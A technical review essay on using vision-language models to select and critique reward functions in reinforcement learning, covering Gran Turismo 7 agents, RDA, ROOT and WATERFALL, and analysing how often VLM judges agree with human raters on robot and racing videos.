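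The evidence that the person mattered is much stronger. With both human comments and the VLM, all ten final agents stayed within the limits. Without the comments, only three of ten did, even though the VLM still chose among five policies in every round. Chance would produce a gap this large only about 0.3% of the time. The version with a person but no VLM also had eight valid agents, compared with three for the version with a VLM but no person. This comparison is less certain, because chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time.

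It's unclear why the VLM's choices didn't keep these agents within the limits. In many rounds, perhaps none of the five policies was clean, so even a perfect judge could only have picked the least bad. Without a person commenting, the reward functions' performance tended to diverge over the rounds, which fits this explanation. The automatic comments may also have contributed, because their prompt asked for an objective summary of the agent's driving and ruled out any opinion on whether it was good or bad. They could report that the agent hit cars in the first corner, but not that it must stop doing so, as a person could.

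The judge may also have made bad choices. It saw at most three minutes of each race, and it was judging policies that hadn't finished learning and might drive less carefully later. Some of Cardenoso and Caarls's results suggested a related problem, that the selected reward functions were overfitted to the random seed used during the search. Counting how many of the five policies in each round were within the limits, and how often the judge picked one of them, would distinguish a shortage of good candidates from bad choices.

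Another useful experiment would be to select policies using a fitness metric. Ma and colleagues already had one, since their final evaluation combines finishing place with two limits on conduct. They could have trained five policies per round as before and kept the one that scored best. If the VLM's choices led to equally good agents, that would be direct evidence that it can replace the metric. Their main evidence for this is instead a separate comparison with ten human judges, who agreed with the VLM almost as often as they agreed with each other.

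### Driving backwards and drifting

Ma and colleagues also tried two goals that, as far as they knew, nobody had attempted with reinforcement learning in Gran Turismo 7: racing as fast as possible in reverse, and drifting (sliding through corners) as much as possible while otherwise racing normally. They ran the search once for each goal, and human evaluators judged that both agents did what the description asked. Videos of both agents are on the project's website.

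These results show that the same system can produce very different behaviour when only the description changes. We can learn little about the judge from them, because there was no version without it. Driving backwards and drifting are also easier to measure than sportsmanship. An engineer could write a rough metric for either in a few lines of code, because a car's heading and velocity show whether it is moving backwards, and the angle between them is a reasonable measure of drifting. Ma and colleagues don't claim that either agent is close to the best possible.

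Drifting later appeared in a system with no VLM. In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) trained one agent that can drive in several styles. Five of the six researchers behind the Gran Turismo search were on the team. They wrote a reward term by hand for each style and trained the agent across a range of weights, so a player can change the weights during use. One term penalises tyre wear. With a negative weight the penalty becomes a reward, and the agent starts to drift. Someone has to think of the right terms, but once the agent is trained, a new mix of styles needs no further search.

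### How new were the reward functions?

A search could match GT Sophy simply by rediscovering its reward function. To test this, Ma and colleagues computed how strongly the generated functions correlated with GT Sophy's on a varied set of recorded races, first with the original weights and then with each function's weights tuned to bring it as close to GT Sophy's as possible. Tuning raised the correlations, but the functions still differed noticeably from the human design.

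The generated reward functions differed much less from each other than from GT Sophy's. Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with one of the generated functions that had beaten GT Sophy, and after tuning, the average correlation with it was nearly 1, so the language model kept writing versions of the same reward function with different weights. Most of the broad types of component were also ones that GT Sophy's designers had used, so the novelty lies in how each component works in detail. For example, 59% of the functions had a specific reward for overtaking without contact, while GT Sophy's has separate terms for passing and for collisions.

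Similarity to GT Sophy's reward function barely predicted how well a policy raced. Its correlation with finishing place was −0.177, and similarity accounted for about 3% of the variation. Evidently, more than one reward function works well for this task, so a filter that preferred functions resembling the experts' would have rejected good candidates.

The lack of variety limits what any judge can contribute. If the five candidates are versions of one design, selecting among them is mostly a slow way to tune weights, because each setting requires a training run. Ma and colleagues tested direct tuning on two of their poorer runs, adjusting the weights until the reward correlated almost perfectly with that of their best run. Retraining improved the finishing places, but in one case the agent also collided more, so two reward functions that correlate almost perfectly on recorded races can still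 train agents that behave differently.

### From filtering rewards to learning them

Three of the six authors took part in a later project that learns the weights from preferences. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, turned the coefficient into something that a training algorithm can maximise. The original can't serve this purpose because it only counts agreements, so a small change in a weight usually leaves it unchanged. Their version replaces the count with a smooth curve. For $N$ pairs of rollouts, let $y_k$ be 1 if the person preferred the first rollout of pair $k$ and −1 if they preferred the second, and let $G$ be the total reward of a rollout. The quantity to maximise is

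$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k \tanh\left(\alpha\left[G(\tau_k^{(1)}) - G(\tau_k^{(2)})\right]\right)$$

When $\alpha$ is large, each pair contributes almost exactly 1 for agreement or −1 for disagreement, which gives the original coefficient when there are no ties. The curve flattens at both ends, so a pair on which the reward function is badly wrong has little influence on the weights. This helps when some of the preferences are mistakes. Such pairs still have a strong influence on the weights under the standard method in preference learning, which minimises a cross-entropy loss based on the Bradley-Terry model.

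In Gran Turismo 7, the new method learned a weight of 7.0 for progress, compared with 1.0 in the default reward function and 0.5 under the standard method. The resulting agents averaged 270.7 seconds for their fastest lap, compared with 276.0 with the default weights and 277.7 with the standard method. A different set of preferences led the new method to reward overtaking and almost ignore collisions, which produced an aggressive driver. Reversing those preferences led it to stop rewarding overtaking and penalise collisions heavily, which produced a timid driver.

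These experiments used 1,429 preferences for fast driving and 118 for the aggressive and timid styles, far more for each goal than the 30 available to the filter. But none came from a VLM. Muslimani and colleagues labelled the fast-driving pairs by lap time and the others by signs of aggression such as collisions and leaving the track. They also used hand-written metrics, such as the number of collisions for the aggressive driver, to choose which trained policies to evaluate.

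## What do systems gain by watching their policies?

In the Gran Turismo search by Ma and colleagues, the VLM judge only selected the winning policy, and a person explained what was wrong with it. Diagnosis matters at least as much as selection for the next round, because a language model needs more information than which policy won to revise the reward function usefully. In three systems from 2026, VLMs help with both selection and diagnosis.

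### How the Reward Design Agent works

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system, RDA for short, that follows Eureka's loop but has GPT-5 look at the policies. One run goes as follows:

1. GPT-5 splits the task instruction into about five to ten subtasks. It then writes several reward functions (four for tabletop robot arms, eight for humanoids) with terms for the subtasks.
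2. Reinforcement learning trains one policy on each function and records three rollouts of each.
3. GPT-5 looks at 20 images from each rollout, describes what the robot did in each subtask, and gives a score of 1 (success), 0.5 (partial success) or 0 (failure).
4. The candidate with the highest average score survives.
5. GPT-5 reads a summary of the survivor's recurring faults, rewords one subtask if that would help, and writes new reward functions.

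The search runs for five rounds. With $K$ rollouts and $J$ subtasks, candidate $n$ has the score

$$\bar{s}_n = \frac{1}{KJ}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J} s_{n,k,j}$$

where $s_{n,k,j}$ is the score for subtask $j$ in rollout $k$. This is pointwise judging, so RDA needs no tournament and no Bradley-Terry model. A three-step scale is coarse, but three rollouts of a seven-part task produce 21 scores, and their average can take 43 different values.

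The average gives every subtask the same weight. In a seven-part delivery task, the delivery itself counts for one seventh of the score, so the search can select a well-behaved policy that stops just short of the target over a clumsy one that reaches it.

RDA still relies on a hand-written success check. GPT-5 sees the check in the environment's code and is instructed to give a large bonus for passing it. In one example, this bonus has a weight of 8, while the other terms' weights total 1.1. GPT-5 also receives the value of each reward term during the rollout, including the bonus, and is prompted to support its scores with these values. This helps with things that are hard to see, such as light contact. But each candidate defines its own terms, so a badly written contact term could make a policy look better or worse than it is.

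### From leaning to pushing

In one of RDA's tasks, a humanoid must walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a target. GPT-5 split the task into seven subtasks, and the third was to place both hands firmly on the rear face of the package.

Under one early policy, the robot leaned its torso on the box and pushed it along in a crouch. The seven scores averaged 0.64. GPT-5 gave the third subtask 0.5, noting that the robot's upper body was against the box and that the hand-contact term was only 0.14 at one point and 0.25 shortly after. It concluded that the reward for moving the box had outweighed the reward for using the hands.

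It then reworded the subtask to require both palms flat on the box throughout the push, and changed the code to match. The new code gives each hand a contact score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the reward for forward motion by the lower score. If the hands score 0.6 and 0, averaging would still give 0.3, but the lower score is 0, so pushing earns nothing until both hands are on the box.

On this task, the policies reached a success rate of 1.0 within the first two rounds, when their alignment score (a rating of how well the behaviour follows the instruction) was only 0.30. Alignment rose to 0.68 over the remaining rounds. A search that selects by success rate alone could make this improvement only by luck, because a policy that leans and a policy that pushes properly both score 1.0.

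### Results against Eureka

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks, with three random seeds each. Both systems used GPT-5, the same instructions and the same computing budget.

| | RDA | Eureka | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop: alignment | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Tabletop: success | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Humanoid: alignment | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
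| Humanoid: success | 0.42 | slightly higher | 0.08 |

Watching made little difference on most of the short tabletop tasks, although only RDA plugged a charger into a socket. The gap in alignment was much larger on the humanoid tasks, where a policy has more ways to reach the goal badly. For example, Eureka's humanoid delivered the package by throwing it.

An ablation on the charger and package tasks started from Eureka, which had an alignment of 0.31, and added RDA's parts one at a time. Continuing from the previous round's best policy raised alignment to 0.35. Adding the analysis of rollouts raised it to 0.82, and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Splitting the task into subtasks raised alignment by only 0.02 but raised success to 1.0.

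The jump from 0.35 to 0.82 probably overstates how much watching improves the way the robot moves. The alignment rating also depends on whether the robot achieved the goal, so part of the rise may simply reflect the charger going into the socket. The package task is a fairer test because Eureka also succeeds at it. On that task, the final alignment scores were 0.68 for RDA and 0.28 for Eureka, still a large difference.

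### When one VLM grades another's choice

GPT-4.1 produced the alignment scores by rating five videos of each policy four times each, on a scale of 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues used it instead of GPT-5 to reduce the risk of bias from using the same model in both roles. But OpenAI made both models, and both work from still images. In a 500-step humanoid episode, GPT-5 gets 20 images about 25 steps apart and GPT-4.1 gets 50 about 10 steps apart, so both could miss a brief kick or stumble.

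A bias that the two models share would look like progress. Suppose that the model used in the search scores each policy as its true quality $q$ plus a bias $b$, and that the model used in the evaluation scores it as $q$ plus a bias $b'$, each with some random noise. Picking the policy with the highest score in the search favours high $q$ and also high $b$. If the biases are unrelated to quality and all the quantities are normally distributed, the genuine share of the measured gain from selection is

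$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Cov}(b, b')}$$

If the two models' biases are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the whole gain is real. If the models have the same bias, and its variance is half that of quality, a third of the gain is not real. Averaging the 60 ratings that Lee and colleagues collected per task removes noise but not bias. Diagnosis could make the problem worse, since GPT-5 also rewrites the reward to produce whatever behavior it scores highly.

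The humanoid results fit this concern. RDA, which selects by a VLM's scores, gets higher ratings from a VLM, while Eureka, which selects by success rate, does slightly better on success. We'd expect each system to do well on the measure closest to the one it selects by, even if people had no preference between the systems.

RDA's advantage is probably at least partly real. A thrown package looks very different from a pushed one, and GPT-4.1 didn't see the reward values that might have misled GPT-5. But Lee and colleagues report no human ratings in the paper or its appendices. One appendix caption mentions "human-coded evaluation", but this refers to the benchmarks' programmed success checks.

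A basic check doesn't need much data. *OSCAR* (2026), which describes a model that generates robot videos, tested GPT-5 as a judge of task success on 100 real videos with human labels. GPT-5 matched the label on 78 of them. It rarely called a failure a success, but it missed about a third of the successes. A similar test for RDA would have people rate how well each video follows the instruction.

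### ROOT: keeping every experiment

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of checks for a system with goals such as making a robot dog canter or a simulated four-legged robot crawl sideways like a crab. Speed is a poor guide to such goals, because a robot dog that should trot may earn a high reward for moving forward while pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging the hind ones.

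Unlike Eureka, ROOT stores every experiment, including failed ones, in a tree. Each entry holds the reward function, the trained policy, the reason for the latest change, the training statistics, a critique of the videos and a summary of what the experiment showed. A link connects each reward function to the one it was based on, so the search can return to a promising design if later changes make it worse.

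ROOT uses three language models to choose the next experiment. The first proposes a change based on the tree. The second must find at least one flaw in the proposal and at least one past experiment that the first overlooked. After some debate, the third picks the reward function to modify and writes exact instructions for changing it. ROOT then trains a new policy from scratch, and Gemini 3.1 Pro critiques videos of it from several angles. If a critique conflicts with the measured speed or survival time, the first model has instructions to trust the measurements.

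When the budget runs out, ROOT compares the stored descriptions of how well each policy matches the task and returns the policy that matches best. The VLM therefore diagnoses policies directly from their videos, but it affects the final selection only through its written descriptions and never compares two videos side by side.

#### What the ablations separate

Sadikoglu and colleagues removed parts of ROOT on three of its seven tasks. The averages were:

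| Version | VLM rating (1 to 5) | Accuracy from simulator data |
|---|---|---|
| Full ROOT | 3.98 | 51.2% |
| No history | 2.80 | 10.7% |
| No history and no video critique | 1.84 | 1.9% |

For the two crawling tasks, accuracy is how often the feet touch the ground in the right pattern. For the canter, it is the share of strides with the right sequence of footfalls, with a penalty if the robot falls.

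The video critique helped when there was no history, but accuracy stayed low until the history was added. Because the history includes all the past critiques, this doesn't show that memory matters more than watching. The comparison lacks a version with history but no video, so we can't tell how much the critique adds to the full system. The accuracy figures also come only from repeated tests of the selected policy, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the search ran again.

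Memory may help even when no VLM watches the policies. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which uses no VLM, keeps the five best reward functions found so far and selects by the task metric. Its average score on six tasks was 2.49, compared with 1.46 for Eureka, on a scale where the benchmark's expert reward scores 1. *R2E* also assigns different roles to the language model, which may account for part of the gain.

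#### Three kinds of evidence

For the final evaluation, Sadikoglu and colleagues used a panel of three VLMs that played no part in the search: Seed 2.1 Turbo, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-4.6V. They also measured performance from simulator data and asked people to compare videos. This is much better protection against circularity than RDA has, although Gemma and Gemini both come from Google.

The panel gave ROOT an average of 4.14 out of 5 across the seven tasks, compared with 3.56 for the best of five earlier methods. ROOT ranked first alone on only two tasks and tied for first on four. Its main advantage was consistency, because each of the other methods did badly on at least one task. The panel also gave good ratings to some gaits that were wrong according to the simulator data, but ROOT ranked first or second on every task in those data too.

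People compared videos from ROOT and the earlier methods on three tasks, without knowing which system produced each video. Leaving out ties, they preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the task. The paper's text doesn't give the number of people or comparisons. Distinguishing 63% from chance at the usual 5% level would take about 60 comparisons, and distinguishing 51% would take over 9,000.

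These preferences are weaker than the panel's ratings might suggest. On the crab crawl, the panel gave ROOT 4.44 and the five other methods an average of 2.98. Yet people chose ROOT at most 63% of the time, even though two of the five methods scored below 2% on the simulator's measure of the crawl. So people broadly agree that ROOT is better, but the VLM ratings may exaggerate its lead.

Sadikoglu and colleagues also ran ROOT's trotting policy on a real robot dog and recorded the forces on its feet. Over seven or eight trials each, ROOT's policy kept a steadier rhythm than the manufacturer's controller and a policy trained on a hand-written reward. The measurement didn't use a VLM, but it compares ROOT with ordinary controllers, not with other automated searches.

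### Searching without a metric or a task description

RDA and ROOT both receive a description of the task. *WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) removes that description as well as the fitness metric. The model that writes the reward functions is given only what the agent can observe and which actions it can take, and a VLM must infer from the images what counts as progress.

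WATERFALL starts with ten reward functions and trains a policy on each. The VLM then compares the policies in a Swiss tournament, which pairs those with similar records and never repeats a pairing. Five rounds need at most 25 comparisons, while comparing every pair would need 45. In one test, both methods produced the same top three, but the tournament cost $8.48 in model fees, compared with $15.40 for every pair. A model then reads each candidate's history and decides whether to continue training, drop the candidate, declare the task solved or rewrite the reward.

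The tasks involve hidden steps. In one, a robot arm has to press a visible button to open a cover and reveal a second button. A VLM can infer the likely goal here because buttons are for pressing, just as it can infer that a key in a game opens a door. Triantafyllidis and colleagues acknowledge that the same behaviour can fit several goals. This approach would be unlikely to infer that someone wants a racing car to drive backwards, since nothing in the images suggests it.

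The evaluation isn't circular, because every task has a true success measure that the search never uses. On the tasks with hidden steps, WATERFALL did better than Eureka, which had both the goal and the metric. In a separate test on one task, the VLM picked the policy with the higher success rate, measured on episodes it hadn't seen, in 169 of 180 comparisons. Triantafyllidis and colleagues also checked all 11 cases in their main runs where the system declared a task solved. In 10 of them, at least 80% of the training runs completed the task at least half the time, as their test required.

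The system benefited from both watching the policies and comparing them in pairs. Learning was much slower when a text record of the same observations replaced the images. When the system judged all the candidates at once instead of in pairs, it reported success on a task it hadn't solved. Seeing more episodes of each policy also helped. With one episode per policy, as in Gran Turismo, the VLM ranked a successful policy first in only 16 of 30 trials, but with three episodes it did so in all 12.

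This is strong evidence that a VLM can replace a success metric in simple visual worlds, but a programmer could easily write the metric for these tasks. For qualities such as sportsmanship, which nobody can write a metric for, there is no true score to check the VLM against, so the test has to involve people.

### Does the choosing help, or the explaining?

*Evolutionary Reward Design and Optimization with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Narin, 2024) gives some evidence about diagnosis alone. It kept Eureka's fitness metric as the selector and added a video of the best policy to the feedback. In the most useful test, GPT-4V revised the same reward functions with and without the video. The best revision scored 6.13 with video and 3.38 without it for a four-legged robot, and 5.42 with video and 4.81 without it for a humanoid. The metric was forward progress, so watching helped even when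 the goal was simply to run fast. The test was small, with one batch of 32 revisions in each condition.

*Language-Model-Assisted Bi-Level Programming for Reward Learning from Internet Videos* (Mahesheka, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a system without selection. It writes one reward function per round, and a VLM compares the robot with a video of a real animal or person, such as a jumping spider, and suggests improvements. The system outperformed Eureka on all five tasks, and ratings of the videos by ten people supported this result. Results were about the same when a person gave the feedback instead of the VLM.

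That finding seems to conflict with the Gran Turismo result, where far fewer agents drove cleanly once a language model took over the commenting. The prompts may explain the difference. Mahesheka and colleagues asked for the major problems and how to fix them, while the Gran Turismo prompt ruled out opinions. *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025), which trains simulated bodies with muscles, also prompts the VLM to be critical and name specific faults.

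| System | Who selects | Who diagnoses | How the results were graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narin | Metric | VLM | Same metric |
| Mahesheka and colleagues | No selection | VLM | Expert's score, people |
| Ma and colleagues (Gran Turismo) | VLM | Person or language model | Race results, conduct limits |
| Lee and colleagues (RDA) | VLM | VLM | Another VLM, success checks |
| Sadikoglu and colleagues (ROOT) | Stored descriptions, based on a VLM's critiques | VLM | VLM panel, simulator data, people |
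| Triantafyllidis and colleagues (WATERFALL) | VLM | VLM | True success |
| Chang and colleagues (R2E) | Metric | Language model | Same metric |

Even with diagnosis, systems still need several candidate reward functions per round. On RDA's two ablation tasks, using eight reward functions per round instead of one raised alignment from 0.46 to 0.84 and the success rate from 0.20 to 1.0. Some of this gain comes from selecting among the candidates, and some from having more attempts for the next round to build on.

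RDA's ablation can't show whether the VLM's choices or its explanations contributed more, because the analysis of rollouts supplies both. Testing two more versions would separate their effects. One would use the success rate for selection and the VLM for diagnosis. In the other, the VLM would select and GPT-5 would revise from numbers alone. Based on the compute use that Lee and colleagues report, running both versions on the same two tasks with three seeds would take roughly 1,600 to 2,400 GPU-hours.

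## How often do VLM judges agree with people?

In the Gran Turismo study, the VLM judge and a person chose the same policy in 74.1% of comparisons, while two people did so in 78.5%. For robot videos, researchers have measured agreement rates from 53%, barely above chance, to 93%. Much of this range comes from which pairs the researchers chose and how they counted agreement, so a rate is hard to interpret without those details.

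### People and GPT-4.1 on the same races

Ma and colleagues randomly picked ten rounds from the runs of their full Gran Turismo system. Each round had ten pairs of policies, for a total of 100 pairs. Ten people who knew the game each labelled 20 to 30 pairs without knowing which policy was which. They worked from the same one-sentence goal as the VLM, and at least two people labelled each pair.

Ma and colleagues tested the judge, GPT-4.1, with three kinds of input to see what it was relying on:

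| Who is compared with a person | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Another person | 78.5% |
| VLM with video and state data | 74.1% |
| VLM with state data only | 71.5% |
| VLM with video only | 63.0% |

With both inputs, the VLM came within 4.4 percentage points of the human rate, and it tended to select policies that people also ranked highly. Ma and colleagues conclude that its preferences can effectively replace human expertise in choosing policies.

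The sample is too small to say how big the gap is. Ten people gave 20 to 30 labels each, for a total of 200 to 300 labels on 100 pairs. Each rate has a margin of error of about 5 points if we treat every label as independent evidence, or about 9 points if we treat each pair as a single piece of evidence. The VLM could agree with people as often as they agree with each other, or its agreement rate could be more than ten points lower.

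Adding state data from the game's log to the video raised the judge's agreement with people by 11.2 points, while adding video to the state data raised it by only 2.7, which could easily be chance. Most of the judge's agreement therefore seems to come from the log, although the people had only the video. A system without such a log, such as one that films a physical robot, would have to rely on something closer to the video-only judge, which agreed with people 63% of the time.

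The judge is still useful when a log exists, because it doesn't need a formula for sportsmanship. But the 74.1% figure is weaker evidence for judging by *watching* than it first appears.

### From agreement to accuracy

Two judges can agree because both are wrong, so an agreement rate is not an accuracy. Ma and colleagues didn't estimate accuracy, but we can do so from their figures with some strong assumptions. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that each person finds it with the same probability $p$ on every pair, and that people make their errors independently. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

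$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.785$$

which gives $p \approx 0.88$. Each person is right about 88% of the time. A VLM with accuracy $q$ agrees with a person at the rate

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Setting this equal to each measured rate and solving for $q$ gives a VLM accuracy of about 82% with both inputs, 78% with state data only and 67% with video only.

Under these assumptions, the 78.5% agreement rate between people is not an upper bound for the VLM, although Ma and colleagues say it can be seen as one. A judge that was always right would agree with a person whenever that person was right, which is 88% of the time. Two people agree less often because either of them can be wrong.

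A VLM can agree with people more than people agree with each other. *WorldSolver* (2026) tests whether language models can write physics simulations. In that paper, a VLM's ratings of the simulations had a correlation of 0.730 with expert ratings, while the correlation between experts was 0.624. I wouldn't make much of the difference, because the figure for experts comes from only 40 cases and the true value could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8.

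#### If people make the same mistakes

Independent errors are a doubtful assumption. Several people watching the same race might all miss the same nudge in a crowded corner. If two people's errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the two agree at the rate

$$1 - 2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

If the correlation between two people's errors is $\rho = 0.3$, an agreement rate of 78.5% implies that each person is right only 81% of the time. Shared errors raise the agreement rate, which makes people look more accurate than they are.

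If people share errors to this degree, the VLM's estimated accuracy could rise or fall. If the VLM's errors are unrelated to people's, its 74.1% agreement with them implies an accuracy of 89%, higher than theirs. If its errors correlate with people's as strongly as people's errors correlate with each other, the same agreement implies an accuracy of only 72%. Agreement data alone can't distinguish these cases. That would take a more reliable verdict on each pair, for example from race stewards with slow-motion replays.

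#### If there is no right answer

For a goal like sportsmanship, some pairs may have no right answer, because reasonable people weigh a small collision against a lost place differently. The judge that agrees with people most often would always give the majority's verdict. If a share $f$ of people hold the majority view on a pair, this judge agrees with a randomly chosen person with probability $f$, while two random people agree with probability $f^2 + (1-f)^2$. The judge's agreement rate is at least as high as the rate between two people, and the rates are equal only if people are unanimous or evenly split.

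So the rate between people is a lower limit on the ceiling. For a human rate of 78.5%, the ceiling lies somewhere between 78.5% and 88%, depending on how the disagreement is spread:

- **All disagreement on a few pairs.** People are unanimous on 57% of pairs and evenly split on the other 43%. The ceiling is then 78.5%, as Ma and colleagues suggest.
- **The same disagreement on every pair.** People split 88 to 12 each time, and the ceiling is 88%.

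In the first case, the VLM looks rather good, because a rate of 74.1% would mean that it matched the unanimous verdict on 92% of the clear pairs. With video only, the figure would be 73%. In the second case, the VLM is 14 points below the ceiling. The individual labels would show which case is closer to the truth, but two or three labels per pair give only a rough idea of how people split.

### Robot arms in R2S-Eval

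In R2S-Eval, Wang and colleagues tested eight open VLMs from three families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The VLMs judged from video alone. The videos came from LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark with 40 tasks, and from the researchers' own calibrated simulation.

To calibrate the simulator, they copied the real robot's joints and cameras and the objects on the table, then replayed recorded movements to check that the same actions still completed the task. They trained one version of each of the six policies on real data and another on simulated data. Across all combinations of policy and task, the success rates of the two versions differed by 2.1 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The videos are therefore a reasonable stand-in for footage of the real robot, although two versions with similar success rates can still behave differently.

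Three annotators judged 200 pairs of videos from each source, using the same four criteria as the VLMs. They had to pick a winner, and their majority vote became the reference. The VLMs matched that vote on 78.0% to 87.0% of the LIBERO pairs, with a mean of 82.9%, and on 88.5% to 93.0% of the pairs from the calibrated simulation. The paper reports a mean of 91.9% for the simulation, but the eight values it lists average 90.9%.

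#### How well would another person have done?

All three annotators chose the same video in 78.5% of LIBERO pairs and 80.0% of pairs from the calibrated simulation. The LIBERO figure equals the human rate in Gran Turismo but isn't directly comparable, because three people all agree less often than two do. When three people split two to one, one of the three pairings of annotators still agrees, so the rate for two annotators is 78.5% plus a third of 21.5%, or 85.7%, on LIBERO and 86.7% in the calibrated simulation.

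An even fairer benchmark is a fourth annotator who has to match the majority of the other three, because the VLMs were also compared with a majority vote, which is steadier than one person's choice. By the reasoning in the previous section, a fourth annotator would match that majority 86% to 91% of the time on LIBERO and 87% to 92% of the time in the calibrated simulation. The average VLM was somewhat worse than this on LIBERO and about as good in the calibrated simulation.

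#### How hard were the pairs?

Three of the six policies completed 58% to 65% of their trials in the calibrated simulation, and the other three completed 2% to 5%. Nine of the 15 possible pairings therefore match a strong policy with one that nearly always failed, so many of the comparisons are easy to judge.

Wang and colleagues had people label 200 pairs in each set, with the outcomes balanced. In each set, 67 pairs showed one success and one failure, 66 showed two successes and 67 showed two failures. The 67 mixed pairs are presumably the easiest to judge. If the average VLM got all of them right, it would have matched people on about 74% of the other LIBERO pairs and 86% of the other pairs from the calibrated simulation.

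Some of those remaining pairs are also easy. In one example, both robots fail to take a block out of a box, but one reaches in and tries to grasp it while the other only trembles. Model size also made little difference in the calibrated simulation, as we'd expect from an easy test. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 4 billion parameters, matched people on 92.0% of pairs, and the largest, with 27 billion, on 90.5%. On LIBERO, agreement rose with size across the three Qwen3-VL models, from 80.5% to 83.5% to 87.0%, although each rate is based on 200 pairs and has a margin of error of about 5 points.

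The policies in a reward search are usually more alike than this. The five policies in each Gran Turismo round came from reward functions of nearly the same design, so the 74% agreement estimated for the harder LIBERO pairs may be a better guide to agreement in a search than the headline rates.

### Other judges and newer models

GPT-4.1 was an old model by late 2026. Several later studies have compared VLMs with people on robot videos, but they use different tasks and measures.

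In *ROBOALIGN-R1*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared nine judges' scores for 50 videos with human scores. For half of the videos, the researchers took recordings of real or simulated robots and damaged the footage, for example by disturbing its timing or appearance. The other half came from video generators. Each judge saw the instruction, the first frame and eight later frames, and scored six qualities worth 10 points in total. For each of the 1,225 pairs of videos, Wu and colleagues then checked whether the judge's scores put the two videos in the same order as the human scores.

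| Judge | Pairs in the same order as human scores |
|---|---|
| RoboAlign-Judge (fine-tuned) | 87.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 56.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.2% |

GPT-4.1's 73.8% is almost the same as its 74.1% in Gran Turismo only by coincidence, because in this test the model never compared two videos directly and many of the pairs show different tasks. The test is also smaller than the number of pairs suggests, since each video appears in 49 of them. Total human scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, so among 50 videos at least 90 pairs must be tied and have no correct order. The paper doesn't explain how it counts these ties.

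The winning judge is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking that Wu and colleagues trained on labelled videos, which raised its rate of agreement with people from 62.4% to 87.6%. The test videos came from the same benchmark as the training videos, so part of the gain may reflect familiarity with this scoring system. Wu and colleagues don't report how often people agree with each other on the 50 videos, so we can't tell how close 87.6% is to the highest rate a judge could reach.

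In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang and colleagues test agreement more directly by having models compare two videos of the same task and give a verdict of win, lose or tie. GPT-5-mini's verdict matched the human label in 82.4% of comparisons. Qwen3-VL-4B agreed with the label in 55.8% before fine-tuning and 83.2% afterwards. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B agreed in only 52.8% before fine-tuning.

#### The 2026 models

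The broadest test of recent models is from Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJudge*. They collected 800 videos of robot grippers, robot hands and human hands from ten video generators. One person rated each video from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the instruction and how physically plausible it was, a second person reviewed the ratings, and an expert settled the final scores. They then compared 29 existing judges with these scores and added one of their own. Five of the results were:

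| Judge | Correlation: instruction | Correlation: physics | Same score as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 34% |
| RoboJudge-9B (fine-tuned) | 0.78 | 0.65 | 47% |

We can translate the correlations into something closer to an agreement rate. If both sets of scores followed a normal distribution, a correlation of $r$ would put two random videos in the same order with probability

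$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For GPT-5.5, this is about 76% for following the instruction and 66% for physics. The translation is rough and would overestimate the results of eight of the nine judges in *ROBOALIGN-R1*, but it suggests that GPT-5.5 does not do much better than GPT-4.1 did in its two tests.

The instruction scores are more relevant for judging policies. Generated videos can break physics in ways a simulator can't, such as a cup that vanishes or a robot that grows an extra hand. A judge that misses those errors could still be good at comparing recordings of real rollouts.

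Newer models didn't always do better. GPT-5.5's overall correlation was 0.618, slightly below GPT-5.2's 0.626. Google's models did improve, from 0.529 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.562 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.630 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. GPT-5.5's overall correlation stayed at about 0.62 whether it was shown two, four or eight frames per second.

The fine-tuned judge again beat much larger general models. But when Ma and colleagues tested RoboJudge-9B on VideoPhy2, a benchmark of mostly non-robot videos, its correlation with human ratings of physics was only 0.35. The correlation was 0.18 for the model they had started from, so some of what RoboJudge-9B learned carried over to other videos.

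High agreement is easier to reach when the judge only has to check a fact. In *$R^3$* (2026), which trains robots to reason in words, three people and three VLMs graded 100 text responses. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same grade as the majority of the people on 93 of them, and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 91. Disagreements were mainly over whether an answer deserved no credit or quarter credit. This shows that recent models can grade short answers about as people do, but it isn't evidence that they can recognise a well-driven lap.

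### Why the rates can't be ranked

| Study | Verdict | Judge | Human reference | Agreement between people | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (Gran Turismo) | Better of two races | GPT-4.1 | Individual people | 78.5% | 74.1% |
| Wang and colleagues (R2S-Eval, LIBERO) | Better of two robot videos | Eight open VLMs | Majority of three | 85.7% | 82.9% (mean) |
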